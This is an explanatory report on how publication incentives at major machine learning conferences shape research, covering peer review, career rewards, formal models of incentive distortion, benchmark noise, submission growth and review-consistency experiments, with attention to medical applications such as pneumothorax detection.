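# Publication incentives in machine learning research and their effect on health applications

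## How machine learning research is published, judged and rewarded

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, of which the three best known are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Papers accepted there weigh heavily in decisions about jobs, promotion and grants, so careers depend on publishing steadily, a situation long known as "publish or perish". Critics, many of whom work in the field, say these conferences favour the number of papers, new methods and large datasets over usefulness to patients and health services.

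### From a model to a paper

A doctoral student who wants a program that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung, making it collapse) on chest X-rays will probably download a public collection of images, such as MIMIC-CXR, rather than collect her own. She trains her model on some of the images and measures how often it is right on the rest. When many groups use the same images, task and score, these form a benchmark, and the best score reported on it so far is the state of the art. If she reaches her score with a new algorithm or a new kind of model, her paper has methodological novelty. A new clinical question, a new group of patients or a new use for an old model is a different kind of novelty.

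Medical benchmarks are looser than this in practice. Participants at the 2024 Machine Learning for Health (ML4H) symposium in Vancouver complained that researchers split MIMIC-CXR into training and test images in very different ways and did not agree on the task or the score (Adibi, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health*). Two papers may therefore both report state-of-the-art results on the same dataset even though those results are not comparable.

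External validation is a harder test, in which the researcher tries the finished model on patients from a different place or time than those it was built on. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, note that machine learning studies commonly test on a random part of the same data that supplied the training images. In their example, which matches the student's project, some pneumothorax images in public datasets show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A model can score well by detecting the drain, but it would fail on untreated patients, the only ones for whom a diagnosis is still useful. Studies that trained a model on chest X-rays from one source and tested it on another have found that performance drops. Even a second hospital's archive may not expose the drain problem, because it will contain drains too, so the test patients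 have to resemble the people on whom doctors would use the model.

### From submission to decision

The student submits her paper by a fixed deadline. In the NeurIPS (2026) timetable, for example, reviewing began on 29 May, authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had five days to reply, and decisions came on 24 September. Reviewers are other researchers, many of whom have submitted papers to the same conference. At NeurIPS they bid for the submissions they want to read, and the review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names.

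An area chair is a researcher who oversees the reviewers for a batch of submissions, leads their discussion and turns their opinions into a recommendation. NeurIPS told area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgement "largely determines our program". In 2026 the conference also began asking them to summarise, before the authors reply, which objections would lead to rejection. A senior area chair guides the decision, according to NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025).

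ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, which makes it possible to see how much room the process leaves for judgement. Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10, where 5 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 means just above it. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found that ICLR accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the decision could depend on which area chair handled them.

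The written criteria do not require researchers to invent an algorithm. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines, reviewers weigh quality, clarity, significance and originality, but originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". Authors can also label a paper "Use-Inspired", the conference's term for research that starts from the needs of a real application, and reviewers of such papers should expect datasets from outside the common benchmarks. If the conferences do favour new methods, the preference lies in how reviewers apply the criteria or in what authors believe reviewers want, and the written rules are not enough to establish whether it exists.

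### What an acceptance is worth

Most sciences give the most weight to journal articles. Computer scientists came to prefer conferences for practical reasons, and in 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), a body of North American computing departments, laboratories and companies, explained these to promotion committees. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* put the wait at seven months for a conference paper and one to two years for a journal article. It put the number of reviews at four or five for a conference and two or three for a journal. Authors could also present conference papers to their peers, but they had a page limit and little time to polish their work.

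The same memo contains a remark by the computer scientist Fred Brooks that any fact discovered about nature is a contribution, however small, but that in a field that studies man-made things, anyone can create something new, so researchers have to show that their creation is *better*. This explains a good deal about machine learning's habits, since a shared benchmark is a quick and easy way to show improvement.

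Reviewed conferences are still computing's primary venue, according to Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, who consider them equal or preferable to journals and note that their acceptance rates are often below 20%. *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (2025) describes differences in venues and tenure priorities as a common source of friction between AI, which favors conferences, and operations research, which favors journals. *Beyond Journals* (2026) reports that computer scientists in Hungary often rework accepted conference papers into journal articles only because the national system gives credit for journal articles. Medicine also favors journals, so a computer scientist who works with physicians has two audiences to satisfy.

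Conference acceptances are valuable partly because of how departments compete. CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments, counts only papers at top conferences. If a new professor spends three years getting a tool into hospital use, the department does not rise in the ranking unless the work also produces such papers. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) describes the resulting loop in software engineering, a neighbouring field, where universities chase rankings, promotion rules count papers at selective venues, and faculty submit and resubmit more of them. Some Chinese universities directly fund papers at top-ranked conferences. *Beyond Journals* observes that since that system began, Chinese researchers have become much more visible at those conferences and have stayed scarce at lower-ranked ones. This pattern is consistent with money steering submissions,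 although Chinese computer science was growing fast anyway.

*ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) tries to estimate how much published work it takes to become a professor. One "ICLR point" is the average effort behind one paper at a top machine learning conference, which Luo estimated by comparing the number of faculty in each area with the number of papers at its leading conferences. A paper at a top computational biology conference counts as 5.34 points, but this figure leaves out computational biologists' journal papers. Luo also examined 57 doctoral students and postdocs who gave job talks at leading computer science departments in 2024–25. Their first-author work averaged about 7.5 points, equivalent to seven or eight ICLR papers. Because the sample leaves out people who were not invited to interview, it cannot show how much each paper improved a candidate's chances.

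Miserocchi and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect. They studied some 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, excluding those who already worked at one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM). They compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors with similar referee ratings, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 4.4 percentage points, and by 5.7 points among students and postdocs. In that early-career group, it also raised the chance of a tenure-track post in the first two years by about 7 points for women, but not for men. Some of the gain may reflect better work, since the accepted papers still had somewhat higher average ratings, but a single acceptance does seem to change careers. The study did not test whether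 spending the same months on a hospital project would have helped their careers less.

Employers sometimes state a publication requirement in job advertisements. The Hindu reported that an NVIDIA advertisement asked for at least eight papers at prominent conferences; after protests, the company called the line an error. Academic bodies advise against counting papers this way. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, urge committees to weigh quality and impact over volume and call a venue's prestige a useful but not definitive sign. They also acknowledge that evaluators increasingly count papers because there are so many, and suspect that this encourages incremental results and fraud. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that the number of papers at leading AI conferences per AI faculty member had doubled within a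 decade to more than 4.5 a year.

The evidence on grants is thinner. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, say that government and industry funding also tends to follow technical novelty, and that projects funded for their novelty often find no money for the later stages. This is their judgement as experienced researchers; they did not analyse grant records.

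### From a paper to a tool that helps patients

A student's project can end when a conference accepts the paper. She chooses a public dataset, designs a method, beats the earlier scores and writes up the results, all within about a year if things go well. If the reviewers reject the paper, she revises it and tries to submit it to another conference soon, because a rival may publish something similar first.

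Developing a tool for the emergency department starts with finding out whether missed or late diagnoses of pneumothorax are a problem in that hospital, and whether a model would help more than another radiologist on the night shift. The team needs data on patients as they arrive, before treatment, and then external validation. Engineers must connect the model to the hospital's imaging system. Doctors and nurses have to learn when to trust it, since people can rely too much on a machine's advice or, after enough false alarms, ignore it. Even an accurate prediction may be useless if it comes too late or repeats what the doctor already knows.

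The next step is to show clinical benefit, a measured improvement in patients' health or care. Varoquaux and Cheplygina treat a deployed algorithm as a health intervention like any other, to be tested in a randomised trial that measures patients' outcomes rather than the algorithm's accuracy. Because a tool changes how a whole ward works, researchers may have to randomly assign entire care units to use it or go without. If the trial succeeds, somebody must monitor the model for years, because patients, scanners and treatments change. The next hospital to adopt the model also has to repeat much of the work.

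Balagopalan and colleagues argue that academics dismiss much of this work as "engineering" and give little credit for validating somebody else's model. The work also takes longer than a doctorate, so a student who attempts it risks her career on one project that could easily fail. Methods papers are still useful, because Varoquaux and Cheplygina want trials only after thorough testing on historical data, and a good methods paper provides that testing. The concern is that most projects end at that stage.

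### The complaint, and what would have to be true

Participants in one of the thirteen roundtables at the 2024 ML4H symposium, on bias and fairness, criticized how research is rewarded. Adibi and colleagues write in their summary that publish-or-perish culture "continues to incentivize quantity over quality and methodology over impact". They add that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR often prioritize new methods and larger datasets over real-world impact.

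The roundtable is modest evidence, though it does establish that researchers who work on health experience the system this way. The participants were discussing barriers to inclusive research, including visa delays and travel costs, and the organisers asked the chairs of each table to write up what people had said. Nobody counted papers or compared accepted work with rejected work. The roundtable is also not independent of the best-known published version of the argument, because one of its chairs, Leo Anthony Celi, co-wrote *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*.

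That earlier paper, by Balagopalan and colleagues, usefully distinguishes machine learning *on* healthcare data from machine learning *for* healthcare. In the first, medicine is a source of interesting technical problems. A student might use chest X-rays, for example, because they are difficult images on which to test a new model. In the second, researchers start with a clinical need and choose whatever method meets it, which may be an old method or no machine learning at all. Work *on* healthcare data is legitimate and can advance the field. It becomes a problem when authors, reviewers or funders mistake it for work *for* healthcare, which is easy to do because both kinds of paper tend to open with similar statements about saving lives.

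The complaint sounds like one claim, but it is a chain of four:

1. Conferences, and the employers and funders who rely on them, reward volume and methodological novelty.
2. Researchers respond to those rewards.
3. As a result, the choice of problems shifts and the quality of the evidence declines.
4. Health applications suffer: fewer useful tools reach patients, or worse ones do.

Any step in this explanation could be wrong even if the others are right. Reviewers may favor new methods without changing what researchers who care about medicine work on. A student may pick a public dataset because no hospital will share its records, whatever reviewers prefer. And a well-tested tool can fail because it doesn't work with a hospital's old software, even if academic incentives are sound.

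The available evidence tests some parts of the four claims better than others. Formal models can show that a reward would distort research if scientists behaved as the model assumes, but not that scientists do behave that way. Conference records and experiments with peer review come closest to testing what venues reward. Surveys of researchers and analyses of papers show stated priorities, which may differ from the ones people act on. Counts of topics and datasets show where effort goes without explaining why. The quality of the evidence can be measured by re-testing reported gains and by systematically reviewing models that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition, though weak statistics can result from researchers' poor training as easily as from their ambition. Clinical trials can establish whether a tool helps patients, but they can't explain why so few tools reached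 a trial.

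## Formal models of how rewards shape research

Most formal models of scientific rewards are based on Goodhart's law. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) quotes the usual short version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version doesn't explain why the measure should fail, or how badly. Modellers have proposed several mechanisms that call for different remedies, so it matters which of them is at work in machine learning.

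### Paying for the task that is easy to count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers often pay a fixed wage when they could measure output and pay for it. One of their examples is a schoolteacher. Exams show how well pupils have learned basic skills, but they measure curiosity and creative thinking poorly. A bonus for exam results makes the teacher work harder on basic skills, partly by taking time from everything else.

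In a simplified version, an employee divides her effort between a task her employer can measure (t₁) and one the employer can't (t₂). Her payoff is:

payoff = salary + a × t₁ − C(t₁, t₂)

Here *a* is the reward per unit of measured effort, and C is the burden of the work on her in time and fatigue. The full model also includes errors in measurement and the employee's dislike of risk. She increases t₁ until one more unit would add as much to C as to her pay. She isn't paid for t₂, so she does only as much of it as she would do for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that this amount is above zero, since people enjoy some of their work. But if both tasks draw on the same hours, doing more t₁ makes each hour of t₂ add more to C, so she does less of it.

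The employer wants both tasks done. Suppose an extra unit of t₁ is worth B₁ to the employer, an extra unit of t₂ is worth B₂, and each unit added to t₁ displaces *k* units of t₂. Leaving out measurement error, the best reward is:

a = B₁ − k × B₂

If the displaced work is valuable enough, this falls to zero or below, and a flat salary is better than any bonus even when the measure of t₁ is perfect. If work on each task helps the other, *k* is negative and the employer should reward t₁ more strongly.

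This could affect how a researcher spends her year. In an invented example, she can write three methods papers, which take four months each, or write one and spend the other eight months validating an existing model at a hospital. She values the finished validation at 3 units, mostly because she cares about it. When a methods paper brings 1 unit of career credit, the year with the validation is worth 1 + 3 = 4 and the year of papers is worth 3, so she chooses the validation. If her department then doubles the credit for a paper, the validation year is worth 2 + 3 = 5 and the year of papers is worth 6, so she drops the validation. She cares about patients as much as before and works the same twelve months, but the department now records three papers from her instead of one.

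The department could draw her back to validation by adding more than 1 unit of credit for it. But it would then have to distinguish thorough validations from perfunctory ones, which the model assumes it can't do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider splitting the work into two jobs, with strong rewards for whoever does the measurable tasks and weaker ones for whoever does the rest. In medical machine learning, that could mean salaried validation staff who aren't judged by their papers. The field evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from sales forces and fast-food restaurants, so the application to scientists rests only on the model's logic.

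### Selection without cheating

The researcher in this example responds to a reward. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, by contrast, researchers are honest and never change their methods to get ahead, so rewards affect research only by determining whose methods the next generation learns.

Their simulation has 100 laboratories. Each has a *power* (W), the chance that it detects an effect that is really there, which starts at 0.8. Each also has a level of *effort* (e) between 1 and 100, which starts at 75 and stands for rigour. A rigorous laboratory reports fewer false positives, meaning effects that don't exist, but it works more slowly:

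false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

chance of starting a study in a given turn = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

In the simulation, one new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each of these papers earns its laboratory one point. After every turn, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten at random again and copies the one with the most points to create a new laboratory, which inherits its parent's habits with occasional small random changes.

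The formulas show why laboratories benefit from carelessness. The table compares a laboratory at the starting level of effort with a careless one over 1,000 turns, leaving out replication.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Studies | 625 | 765 |
| True findings published | 50 | 61 |
| False findings published | 28 | 138 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 69% |

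The careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as much. It also makes slightly more true discoveries because it runs more studies, but a reader can't tell them from the false ones.

Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the simulation 50 times for a million turns. When effort was fixed and power could change, both power and the false positive rate rose to 100%, so every study produced a positive result. They call this case unrealistic, since no laboratory could get away with it. In a more plausible version, they held power at 80%, as a watchful institution might, and let effort change. Effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

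The modellers then added replication, in which one laboratory repeats another's published study, on terms meant to favour honesty. Journals accepted every replication, and each earned half the credit of a new result. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points, a hundred times what it had earned for the paper. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1% to about 8%, yet effort still collapsed. Fixing replications at half of all studies slowed the decline but did not stop it.

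A simpler simulation with only careful and careless laboratories explains this. With enough replication, the careful laboratories scored higher on average, but the highest scores went to careless ones that escaped detection by luck. Since the program lets the top scorer in each group of ten reproduce, the best score matters more than the average. The result therefore depends on how steeply a field rewards its top researchers, and it might not occur in a field that gave most of its jobs to solid but unspectacular ones.

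Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real research. Across 44 reviews of studies published in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, the average statistical power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no upward trend, although methodologists had complained about low power since 1962. This is consistent with the model, but poor statistical training could also explain it. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive and that careers also depend on the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues, which may be enough to stop the decline in some fields.

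### The luckiest method on a benchmark

Machine learning papers rarely test a hypothesis that is simply true or false. The closest equivalent of a false positive is a method that tops a benchmark without being better than competing methods, which can happen through selection alone.

Suppose 20 groups each build a method with a true accuracy of 80% and test it on their own random set of 400 cases. Scores will vary around 80% because each group draws different cases. The standard error, which is the typical size of this evaluation noise, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring method should score about 80 + 1.87 × 2 = 83.7%. The group that built it can report a gain of almost four points in good faith, but the gain will disappear on new patients. With 10,000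 test cases per group instead of 400, the expected top score would be only 80.7%.

Such a record also hinders real progress. Another method with a true accuracy of 82% has less than a one-in-five chance of beating 83.7% on 400 new cases. Reviewers who insist on state-of-the-art results would probably reject it, even though it is better than the method they accepted because of a lucky result.

On a real benchmark, all the methods are tested on the same 400 cases, so their errors are not independent. For example, most of them may misread the same blurred X-ray. Some of the luck then raises or lowers every score together, and only the rest affects the ranking. If the scores of any two methods have a correlation of 0.75, the luck that affects the ranking has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.75) = 1 point, and the expected top score falls to about 81.9%. Rankings on shared cases are therefore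 more reliable than the independent calculation suggests, but the scores are not, because an easy set of cases would make every method look better than it is.

Repeated use of the same test cases, by contrast, raises the expected top score. If each of the 20 groups tries ten variants on the test cases and reports its best, the winner is the best of 200 attempts, and with independent errors the expected top score would be about 85.5%. Variants of one method tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller. All these figures assume that the methods are equally good, which is the worst case. Measurements of evaluation noise from actual medical competitions are a better guide to its importance than any invented example.

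### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

In the models so far, the people who hand out rewards never change their behaviour. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets them adapt too. Authors choose between *acceptance-oriented* research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and *exploratory* research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between checking a paper's important claims carefully and *proxy assessment*, which means judging the paper by signs of merit that are easy to check, such as polish, a familiar structure or the score from an AI tool. In both groups, the more rewarding practice gradually spreads.

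With *x* as the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and *y* as the share of reviews that rely on proxies, the advantage of each shortcut in their illustration is:

author's gain from acceptance-oriented work = −0.1 + 0.4y

reviewer's gain from proxy assessment = −0.2 + 0.4x

The author's equation comes from assumed acceptance rates and payoffs. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and these rates are reversed for proxy reviewers. An acceptance adds 1 to the author's payoff, while producing an exploratory paper subtracts 0.2 and producing an acceptance-oriented one subtracts 0.1. The reviewer's equation reflects workload, because acceptance-oriented papers arrive in greater numbers or take longer to check, which makes reviewers more tempted to take shortcuts.

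Authors therefore switch to acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews rely on proxies, and reviewers switch to proxies once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. If both shares are below these thresholds, the community settles into exploration and careful review. If both are above, it settles into acceptance-oriented work and review by proxy, and no individual gains by switching back alone. If only one threshold has been crossed, the outcome depends on the starting shares and how quickly each group adapts.

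The conference accepts 65% of papers in either state, so its statistics look the same, but the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 in the exploratory state to 0.39 in the acceptance-oriented one. That 40% loss follows from Liu and colleagues' assumption that an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an accepted exploratory one. When they raised that figure to 1.2, the value per submission in the acceptance-oriented state rose to 0.78, making it the better state, and researchers behaved as before. The model can show how a community gets stuck in one state, but only evidence about the papers can show whether that does harm.

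Its results on reform are more useful. A permanent programme of careful, externally funded audits is certain to move the community out of the bad state only if it covers more than three-quarters of submissions. A large enough reward for careful reviewing also works, and it can end once both authors and reviewers have changed their habits. But careful reviewing is no longer enough to sustain exploration if acceptance-oriented papers are so much easier to produce that authors can submit two for every exploratory one. The basic model has no limit on acceptances. With a limit added, a community that started out careful kept its careful reviewers, but about a quarter of its authors did acceptance-oriented work.

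AI tools that write papers and reviews motivated the model, and some evidence supports the links it assumes. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviews resemble one another far more than human reviews do, and that their ratings are less informative about which papers a conference accepts. Having an AI system rewrite a paper significantly raised its AI review scores. The study used a single prompt for its AI reviewers, so rewriting might raise scores less under other set-ups. Reviewing workloads are heavy, and ICLR handled 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference. Nobody has estimated how strongly that load pushes reviewers towards shortcuts. Liu and colleagues present their result as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference.

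*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) adds a journal editor and lets reviewers decline invitations. In that model, submitting an AI-written report is unattractive until AI reaches a critical level of capability, and until then only conscientious reviewers accept invitations. This suggests that a review system could look stable for years and then change quickly as AI improves.

### A race to publish, tested on proteins

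The model with the closest test against real research concerns speed. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, imagine two scientists who may be working on the same project without seeing each other's progress. The longer a scientist works, the better the result, but the greater the risk that her rival publishes first and takes most of the credit. Her expected payoff is roughly:

potential of the project × quality of the work × expected share of the credit

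The payoff also shrinks the longer it takes to arrive. *Potential* is how important the project would be if it succeeded. Projects with more potential attract more rivals, which makes scientists hurry, so the model predicts that the most important projects will be the most poorly executed.

Testing this requires a measure of quality separate from importance. Most fields lack such a measure, but structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have one. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how precisely each proposed structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts that scientists would have known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated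 potential with proteins at the 10th.

Teams were about 60% more likely to race to solve a high-potential protein than a low-potential one, although races were uncommon for both. Scientists solved the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Adjusting for size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so greater difficulty probably explains little of it.

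A comparison between two kinds of laboratory gives better evidence that competition lowers quality. Publicly funded structural genomics groups had to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Their structures of unimportant proteins were about as good as those from other laboratories. The structural genomics groups took more time on important proteins, while the other laboratories took less. Hill and Stein attribute a quality loss of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but skill or equipment can't easily explain a difference that appears mainly where the rewards are large.

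They also ran a survey experiment. Structural biologists who imagined that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined no rival, and they planned slightly fewer quality checks. Researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would hurry. The survey did not cover computer science, and fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted completed it.

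The lost quality matters for medicine because drug designers need precise structures. About 35% of the structures from outside the genomics groups were not precise enough to meet a common threshold for drug design. Later teams made up most of the shortfall, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning. Hill and Stein put the cost of these repairs at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), they found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If a penalty of that size is enough to make people rush, the rewards don't need to be extreme to affect quality.

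### How well the assumptions fit machine learning

The multitask model fits well in one respect, because departments can count conference papers, as CSRankings does, much more easily than they can judge a hospital validation. Its weak point is *k*, the amount of one kind of work that the other displaces. *k* is probably large for a doctoral student with only one year available. In a big group where one person develops methods and another works with the hospital, *k* could even be negative, because a successful methods paper might attract the money and staff that make the validation possible.

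Smaldino and McElreath's model assumes that publications determine who trains the next generation of researchers. In machine learning, acceptance at ICLR does improve some researchers' job prospects, and students learn their habits from supervisors. Chance in reviewing, which NeurIPS has measured by sending the same papers to two committees, would further increase the reward for submitting many papers. Replicating a result by rerunning a published program is far cheaper than repeating a psychology experiment, but a rerun on the same benchmark reproduces any lucky score. Only new test cases can expose the luck, and in medicine those are slow and expensive to obtain.

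Hill and Stein list what a field would need to show the same pattern: agreement on which projects are promising, a real penalty for finishing second, and quality that comes from steady work. In machine learning, popular benchmarks provide the agreement, a method that only matches an existing record is hard to publish, and careful validation takes steady work. Conference deadlines may matter more than rivals, though, because they cut every project short on the same date, whether or not it has competitors.

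The models describe how effort moves between tasks and how weak evidence spreads, but none of them includes patients. They can therefore support at most the first part of the argument about health applications, that incentives change research. They also can't show how large the effect is, because the modellers chose most of the parameter values. They are better at ruling out reassuring answers, such as the idea that researchers' honesty is enough to protect against weak evidence.

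To separate incentives from other possible causes of weak papers, researchers need a comparison like Hill and Stein's, in which two groups worked on similar proteins under different rewards. A similar study in medical machine learning would compare teams that need conference papers for their careers with teams that do not, all working on the same clinical problem with similar access to patients' records.

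## What conference records and peer review experiments show

Conferences publish enough about how they operate to test whether researchers benefit from submitting more papers and whether reviewers prefer new methods, as the formal models assume. The evidence is much stronger for the first assumption than for the second.

### The growth in submissions

NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), which takes the last figure from Japan's RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) puts the 2026 total at around 40,000, but gives no source and does not say what the number includes. The 2025 figure covers only valid papers in the main track, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025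 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Datasets and benchmarks have a separate track, as do position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The 40,000 might cover all tracks, or include papers that were registered and then abandoned, but that is a guess, so 30,709 is the safer figure for measuring growth.

ICML grew even faster. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, including 743 position papers. An unofficial count by the forum user root, in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, gives 4,955 ICLR submissions in 2023 and 7,304 in 2024. ICLR's own figures (2026) are 11,603 for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026.

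The figure of about 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027 is unofficial. Hiemstra (2026) gives it in a social media post, with a screenshot of another researcher, Denny Zhou, saying that the conference received more papers than in all its previous years combined. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing *Nature*, say only that submissions "look set to exceed 60,000". If the figure is right, submissions tripled in a year, even though ICLR had just capped the number of papers per author. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that scholars complained of a "guillotine" after record submissions forced organisers to make cuts.

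Up to 2026, acceptances grew along with submissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 main-track papers in 2025, or 24.5%, about the same share as in earlier years. Its organisers say this was comfortably below the venue's capacity, so space played almost no part in their decisions. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27% between 2025 and 2026, but it still accepted 1,653 more papers. For most of this period, the conferences therefore behaved much like those in the basic model by Liu and colleagues, which has no limit on acceptances. Because of this growth, a researcher who still publishes two conference papers a year, as she did in 2021, now looks less productive relative to her rivals if a hiring committee counts papers.

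The acceptance rates also make rejection look more final than it is. ICLR (2026) calculates its 27.4% acceptance rate from all valid submissions, including 5,042 papers that authors withdrew, many of them probably after seeing poor reviews. The conference accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. Withdrawn and rejected papers count as new submissions when authors send them to another conference, so some papers appear in more than one conference's total.

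### Growth before and after capable AI tools

The chairs of ICLR 2027 wrote, in an explanation published with the conference's new submission policies, that much of the growth in submissions came before AI tools that write papers could do a substantial share of research. NeurIPS submission counts partly support this. Submissions grew by about 24% a year between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, NeurIPS would have received about 26,800 papers in 2026, but it received about 4,000 more than that.

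Submissions to ICLR broke from their earlier trend later and more sharply. By the unofficial count, they grew by about 53% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, ICLR would have received 17,900 papers in 2026, close to the actual 19,525, and about 27,500 in 2027, less than half of the reported 60,000. These projections are rough. Researchers were already using chatbots to polish their writing in 2023, so the earlier trend already reflects some AI use, and no field can grow by half every year for long. Still, something new seems to have happened between the 2026 and 2027 deadlines.

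AI is an obvious possible explanation for the jump in submissions. Raffel, a machine learning researcher, gave a coding agent a few example papers and an outline of the research process. After a few hours on one computer, the agent had produced a plausible submission to a workshop, a less selective meeting held alongside a conference. *What is the purpose of ACL conferences* (Reiter, 2026) reports a similar jump at language processing conferences, from 8,000 submissions in a 2025 review cycle to about 17,000 in the equivalent 2026 cycle.

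The effect of AI writing is easier to isolate in management research, which had no boom like machine learning's. Murray (2026) reports in *More Versus Better* that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and that AI-generated writing accounted for nearly all of the rise. Machine learning has grown far more. Total submissions to arXiv, where scientists in many fields post papers before review, doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026), while the AI category grew about sixfold, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 028*. Scientists in every field can use the same writing tools, so the difference probably reflects the number of people and the amount of money entering AI, though AI researchers may also use the tools more.

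About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author qualified to serve as a reviewer, and the chairs say that such papers make up much of the recent rise in submissions at ICLR and elsewhere. Organisers rejected a quarter of these papers without full review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the programme committee. About 40% of these papers had an author who had submitted more than one paper of this kind. An influx of newcomers would increase the number of papers even if nobody felt pressed to publish, so the totals alone do not show that careers depend on volume. Counts per person are better evidence, and Chen and colleagues found that the number of top conference papers per AI faculty member had doubled.

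AI speeds up some parts of research more than others. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are scientists' impressions, and Google sells the tools in question, but the study's conclusion that the bottleneck moves to testing and checking fits medicine well. A program can draft a paper on pneumothorax detection overnight, but researchers who want to test the method on a hospital's next thousand patients still have to wait for those patients to arrive.

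### Two committees, the same papers

Whether researchers benefit from submitting more papers depends on how reliably reviewers tell good papers from bad. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees independently review about a tenth of the submissions. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

Two committees can agree on most papers and still produce this result, which people often misquote as showing that half of all decisions are random. Suppose two committees each accept 250 of the same 1,000 papers, and half of each list overlaps. Both accept the same 125 papers, each accepts another 125 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 625. They agree on 750 papers, mostly because they agree on what to reject. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the second experiment and reported in *Has the Machine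 Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, close to the 25% in this example. Two committees that chose their lists at random would share about a quarter of them, so an overlap of a half is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The committees agreed least on which papers deserved a spotlight or a talk, the distinctions that build a paper's reputation. In 2021, each committee chose between 25 and 29 of the duplicated papers for one of these, and three papers were on both lists.

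Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, followed up on its papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect check because they measure attention, which a paper can get by being fashionable.

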